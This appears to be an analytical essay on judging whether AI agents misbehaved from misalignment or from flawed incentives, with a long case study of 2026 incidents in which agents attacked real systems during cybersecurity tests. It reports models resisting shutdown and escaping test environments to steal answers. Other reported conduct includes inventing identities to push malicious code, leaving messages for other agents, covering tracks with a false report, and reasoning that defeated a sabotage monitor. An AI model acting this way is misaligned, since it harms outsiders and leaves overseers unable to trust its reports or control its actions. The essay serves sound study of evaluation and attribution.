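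Palisade replies that it never claimed to have found a survival drive. It describes models that resist being turned off "in order to continue pursuing their goals", and suggests that current training makes them pursue tasks too hard. Both groups attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task. Palisade also objects that at least one model, Grok 4, still resisted under the clarified wording. More broadly, it argues that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour, so finding one reveals little about why the behaviour occurred. The same applies to prompts that provoke bad behaviour, so it matters how long the researchers had to search for a prompt.

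A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. In the commenter's view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems has worked out that being switched off would prevent an agent from achieving almost any goal. The commenter adds that explicit instructions may currently outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help an agent with its task. A reply argues that a model protecting one particular task is enough to explain the experimental results, even if it hasn't learned to preserve itself in general.

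Thorstad is sceptical for other reasons. The experiment used a single task that involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. Those are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the experiment, but they don't explain why Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after a fairly clear instruction, which is difficult to attribute to ambiguity alone.

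The same problem arises with the purchasing agent. If the firm states that split orders count towards the limit and the agent stops splitting them, the firm still does not know whether the agent had misunderstood the rule or stopped only because it was told to. The firm therefore has little basis for giving the agent access to something that no rule covers yet.

### What a test can miss

An edit can change more than the investigator intended. In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking often copied known answers into a solution that was supposed to work on new problems. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. They attribute the copying to poor judgement. But requiring such a note also suggests to the model that somebody will read it, so a model that cheated knowingly might have stopped too.

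A more serious difficulty is that the agent may recognise the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that testing is worthless if a misaligned agent always knows whether it is in a test, because it will behave well until it is deployed and then do what it wants. The paper's solution is to make tests and real tasks indistinguishable and to erase the agent's memory between them, which is possible because the agent is a program.

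A small calculation shows why this works. Let a misaligned agent gain 1 from behaving badly on the real task and lose 1 from behaving well on it, and let the firm deploy only agents that behave well in all $N$ tests. Since the agent can't tell the occasions apart, it has to choose one probability $g$ of behaving well on each. Its expected gain is

$$g^N (1 - 2g),$$

which is highest when $g = N/(2N+2)$. With one test, the agent behaves well a quarter of the time and therefore passes 25% of the time. With three tests, it behaves well 37.5% of the time on each but passes all three only about 5% of the time. If it behaved well more often, it would pass more often but gain less from being deployed.

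The firm can copy this by mixing old orders with real ones and restoring the agent to the same state before each. The agent may still notice some differences, but the paper finds that enough tests can screen out misaligned agents even when they have some clues about which orders are tests. In the paper's model, however, an aligned agent never misbehaves. Incentive followers split orders too, so the firm should use test orders that give them no reason to.

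Some incidents can't be repeated. To repeat one, an investigator needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, suppliers will have changed their prices and stock since the original order. A language model can imitate the suppliers' replies, but this may make it easier for the model being tested to recognise the test. The firm should start saving message histories and file copies before it has a reason to investigate, because it can't recreate them afterwards.

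Finding no sign of misalignment is often weak evidence. Suppose a search exposes a misaligned agent 30% of the time and never flags an incentive follower. If it finds nothing, the posterior probability of misalignment falls from 8.4% to 6.0%, which is at the threshold for replacement. Three such searches that find nothing would lower it to 3.0%, but only if they are independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its security incidents later revealed.

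### When to stop testing

The firm should stop testing when the next test, including the cost of waiting, would cost more than it is worth. After a good result from the delivery-penalty test, the posterior is 2% and certainty would be worth about 19, so any further test that costs more than that is a waste. After a bad result, certainty would be worth about 39, so the firm has more reason to keep testing, even though the result is already alarming.

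The delivery-penalty test doesn't need a fixed number of orders either. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for deciding after each observation whether to stop. The investigator chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a rate $\beta$ of missed misalignment, then updates the Bayes factor after every order. The investigator accepts the misalignment explanation if the factor reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts the incentive-follower explanation if it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise continues the test.

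If, without the delivery penalty, an incentive follower splits 5% of large orders and a misaligned agent keeps splitting 14%, each split order multiplies the factor by 2.8 and each order left whole multiplies it by about 0.905. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. Three split orders in a row would be enough to find the agent misaligned, and 23 whole orders in a row would be enough to clear it. On average, the test takes roughly 45 to 50 orders, whichever explanation is right. A test with a fixed number of orders would need about 90 for the same error rates.

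The firm may check the result after every order because Wald's limits account for repeated checks. If it instead ran an ordinary 5% significance test after every order and stopped at the first significant result, its false-alarm rate would be well above 5%.

Wald's error rates don't depend on a prior, but the decision that follows does. With a prior of 8.4%, the upper limit corresponds to a posterior of about 62%, where the firm should do both, and the lower limit to just under 1%, where it should repair only the incentive. Four whole orders in a row would bring the posterior below 6%, but stopping there would be unwise, because a split on the next order would push it back above the threshold and a few more orders cost little.

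The rates hold only if one of the two predictions is right. If the agent's true rate without the penalty is 9%, perhaps because of an incentive nobody has listed, the test will still usually end within about a hundred orders. But it will indicate misalignment a little under half the time, and the result will depend mostly on chance. The firm should therefore check the final rate against both predictions before it acts.

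### Making the wait safer

Temporary restrictions reduce the harm a misaligned agent can do during a test. They are most useful against harm the firm can't undo. The firm can block the agent from sending documents to outsiders, cap its weekly spending, and require a person to approve any payment to a new supplier. It should also avoid giving the agent new powers or running more copies of it until the firm has the test result.

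If such limits reduce the monthly harm from a misaligned agent by 90%, the expected cost of waiting falls from about 5 a month to about 2. The limits are therefore worth using if they cost up to 3 a month in staff time and lost savings, or more if the agent could otherwise cause a large loss all at once.

The restrictions must not change the behaviour the firm is testing. If every small order went to review, splitting orders would no longer avoid it, and an agent that wanted to escape review would stop splitting them for the same reason as an incentive follower. The firm can instead let the agent place split orders as before and have someone check them before the supplier ships. This works only as long as the agent doesn't know about the check.

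The firm should also set a deadline, since a restriction that seems to work makes it easy to postpone the decision. If the test has no clear result by then, the firm should repair the incentive and replace the agent, as it would have done without a test.

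## How the 2026 AI agent incidents were attributed, and which attributions changed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers attacked real computer systems during security tests. The investigators faced the same problem as the purchasing firm, but with much higher stakes. Anthropic, one of the developers, published an explanation before running the experiments that could check it, then revised the explanation six weeks later.

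### The first attribution

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

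Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). In effect, its baseline was an incentive follower that believes everything it can reach is simulated. Such an agent attacks whatever it finds because attacking is the task. Anthropic pointed out that the models had pursued only the assigned exercise, and that the newest of the three had stopped once it recognised a real target. But it criticised the lengths Mythos 5 went to, and warned that three incidents were not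 a controlled comparison.

Evidence about what the models believed came mostly from their written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Both an honest mistake and a rationalisation would leave such a record. When Anthropic later simulated similar exercises, in every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it claimed that the systems or the people were fake. If both explanations nearly always produce this claim, the claim's Bayes factor is close to 1.

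### What changed the view of Mythos 5

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its confident statements about what the models had believed. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions. Most of the new evidence concerned Mythos 5.

The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three of them, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

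This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it doesn't rule out an honest mistake. The copies were asked to classify each result and saw it without the surrounding context. The original model wasn't asked to classify the results, and its prompt had said there was no internet access. An honest agent that trusted the prompt would also discount realistic details.

A second experiment tests the July baseline more directly. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, it should attack less often when it suspects the target is real. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding output to make the signs that the system was real clearer. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test network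 in about 45% of re-runs, the same as without the edit.

Mythos 5 dropped its original plan when it was told unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet. In 22% of re-runs, it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model was not indifferent to whether its victims were real, but it needed something close to certainty before it held back. Requiring that much proof before it stopped attacking was reckless, even if it would rather not have hurt real people.

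In a third experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, just before points where the model had taken harmful actions. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. This complicates the advice to clarify an instruction and see whether the behaviour stops, because a clarification can work in a short test but become less effective during a long task.

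Some of the other evidence is weaker. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Readings of the model's internal activity suggested doubts that it had not written down. Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### The model that stopped and the model that asked no questions

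In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped. When it re-ran the model from the same point for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the outcomes were strongly correlated across stretches, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, so a single stop was poor evidence of a sound disposition.

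The incentives were also flawed. The model's target had shut down automatically, leaving the model with a task it could not finish and no approved way to quit. Anthropic re-ran the model with an instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and in every re-run it gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's systems. Anthropic is less worried about this model than about the others, although it has not investigated the case in the same depth.

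Opus 4.7 needs a different baseline. It wrote that its target was a real website. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the record, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it claimed to have permission, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. Opus 4.7 changed its conduct when it learned that it had no permission, as an incentive follower that believed it had permission would.

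| Model and edit to its record | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no edit | Acted outside the test network in about 45% |
| Mythos 5, plainer signs of a real system | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5, unambiguous statement that the system was real | Original plan fell to 0%, but 22% sought a simulated route |
| Opus 4.7, no edit | Acted against the company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7, record showing an established business | 67% |
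| Opus 4.7, notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Anthropic still calls Opus 4.7 reckless, because it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. But a plain prohibition stopped it, which suggests that an incentive flaw explains most of the attack. The momentum effect leaves some doubt, since the prohibition might have worked less well if the model had read it many turns earlier.

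Similar accidents at other companies also point towards the test environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models, mistakenly given internet access in an exercise run by Irregular, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a third case, in which a testing error let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploit a real website. Since models from three developers made much the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, which could be the exercises but could also be training that rewards persistence.

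### Trying other models on the same records

Anthropic also re-ran the records with different models, keeping the situation fixed. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of re-runs, while most of the other models held back in 53% to 100%. In the research model's record, at the point where that model began attacking unrelated systems, it hardly ever held back, but neither did Opus 4.7 or the newer Opus 5. Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

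These comparisons are probably biased against the model that produced each record. Anthropic chose the points because that model went on to do harm there, and that model was continuing its own reasoning while the others were continuing another model's. Opus 4.7 also did worse than most other models on its own record, holding back in about 17% of re-runs.

New simulations avoid this bias. In capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. The gap is good evidence that something about Mythos 5 contributed to its behaviour. But the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and any model that said its surroundings were simulated was correct.

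Anthropic looked for the cause in training and found no single cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 more impossible tasks of this kind. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

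Anthropic also suspects that models trained largely in simulations learn to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. If so, a flaw in the training environment gave the models a lasting tendency that correcting the instructions of one exercise would not remove.

### The UK test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a separate incident in its own tests in late July. It ran two exercises 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer developer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

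One possible baseline is an incentive follower that makes full use of a permissive test. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had provided internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI admitted, in remarks quoted by The Record, that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident. It was more careful than Anthropic had been in July about what the model believed. Its technical report, in a passage Willison quotes on his weblog, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

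If the test alone explained the behaviour, the other models should have behaved similarly. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That leaves one such run among the other six models' 79. If all seven models had been equally likely to take unauthorised actions, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for nine or more of the ten bad runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

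That calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that Mythos 5 left public messages for other agents taking the test, and that later agents found and followed them. One run's misconduct may therefore have caused another's.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of re-runs from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The bias towards the model that wrote the record applies here too, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. This result and the original runs make it hard to attribute the attack to the test alone.

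The two analyses seem to disagree about whether warnings reduce attacks. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited the model's own notes before the attack to say that real people could be harmed, the model attacked in 13% of re-runs instead of 83%. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI stated clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and the attack rate did not fall. Timing may explain some of the difference. Once an attack was under way in Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 abandoned it only 2% of the time, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. A model may also give more weight to its own notes than to a message from somebody else.

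The model could also recognize that a system was real and still believe the people involved were simulated or acting. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model considered the code-hosting site "genuinely real", but it apparently still took the developers for part of the exercise. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm in Anthropic's simulations, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

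AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It is adding live monitoring, tighter internet controls and checks that each exercise has a legitimate solution. If AISI had blamed only the model, the next agent would have entered the same permissive environment, where GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken two unauthorised actions. Whoever next gave Mythos 5 internet access would have had no warning about the model if AISI had blamed only the environment.

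The UK case also shows that two findings from Anthropic's September assessment do not hold for the model as a whole. The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents, but it did not cover AISI's test. In that test, Thubron reports, Mythos 5 left messages for other agents and edited a false report to cover its tracks after someone challenged it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

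In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Thubron reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Thubron also reports that a later investigation found the attack had lasted more than four days and had compromised accounts on four other services.

An incentive follower that will use any route to a good score would have a reason to steal the answers, and OpenAI could remove that reason by storing them out of reach. But breaking into another company also requires a willingness to do harm, so an incentive flaw doesn't fully explain the attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, with a similar message board, and ran eight of its released models in it. None attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained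 on exploitable tasks did so in 38% of runs. So the situation alone was not enough to make the released models attack, and training on flawed rewards made a large difference. However, the simulation was much simpler than the real event and tested Claude models, so it can't show how OpenAI had trained its agents or why they attacked.

OpenAI addressed both possible causes. It tightened its requirements for alignment throughout a model's life, isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and spent more on systems that monitor the models' written reasoning. If it had only hidden the answers, the agents would still have been willing to attack outsiders. Retraining the agents without other changes would have left them a way out of the test environments.

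Spending on monitoring may provide less protection than it seems to. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Relying on a model's stated beliefs can therefore mislead an automated monitor much as it misled Anthropic's investigators in July.

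### What a wrong attribution would have cost Anthropic

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, and that the models should have behaved properly when the seal failed. Both can be true, because an accident that needs two faults can be prevented by fixing either one. Asking which fault "really" caused the harm is therefore less useful than asking what each would do if left unfixed.

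If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, it would have sealed the environments but left Mythos 5's tendency to cross their boundaries unchanged. The model also showed this tendency outside security exercises. In simulated software and data work, it tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of the runs it could not otherwise finish. Anthropic found that the filters on its general-release models would have blocked all three of the July incidents, so safeguards would have reduced the danger in ordinary use. But the monitor designed to catch sabotage would probably have missed Mythos 5.

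If Anthropic had blamed only the models, it might have replaced Mythos 5 and left the internet connection open. The replacements, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated exercises, so one of them would probably have reached a real target eventually.

The July mistake did fairly little harm because Anthropic acted before it had settled on an explanation. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found suspicious records and tightened its environments while the investigation continued. These precautions made sense under either explanation. The later measures depended more on the September findings. Anthropic expanded the training that rewards a model for accepting failure and added impossible exercises to its pre-release tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows that the system card for a later model has a section on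 the tendency to publish harmful material in public software registries.

### How far to trust developers about their own models

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it revised its July explanation in a way that reflected worse on its model. A developer concerned only with its reputation could have left that explanation unchanged. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 record, so outsiders can check its interpretation, and admitted that an earlier decision about training had probably contributed.

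But the first account also shows that a developer in a hurry is likely to adopt the explanation more favorable to its model. Anthropic did so in that account, which it published a week after starting its review. It discovered the fourth incident only while assembling records for METR, so the outside investigation improved the evidence even before it began.

The September assessment still has weaknesses, because Claude models simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer re-runs and language models graded most of the results. People designed the grading and read the flagged cases, but could not check everything. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is too harsh or too lenient will usually be so in both. The finding that conduct stayed at about 45% is therefore better supported than any single rate of misbehaviour.

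The investigators also chose which points to re-run and which edits to make after reading the records, so they might have tested ideas on the same records that had suggested them. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) take explicit precautions against such circular analysis. They use a Bayesian model to estimate how much each of 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six not, affects unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's simulations from scratch partly address the same problem, but Anthropic designed them to resemble incidents it had already interpreted.

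Anthropic says it still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its re-runs or its readings of internal activity, because researchers have more experience with the first two. That view is defensible in general but harder to accept for these incidents, because the models' accounts had led to the July error and the re-runs exposed it. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

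Outside checks are limited by the access that developers allow. AISI's work is valuable because it ran its own tests and published its own conclusions. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a later model from AISI before release. METR has the widest access to the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November.

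The review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October can't fill the gap, because it covered only Anthropic's risk report. Even reviewers with greater access may not be able to publish everything they see. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. If its report on the incidents appears under similar terms, readers will learn whether METR agrees with the September attribution, but they may not be able to check its reasoning.
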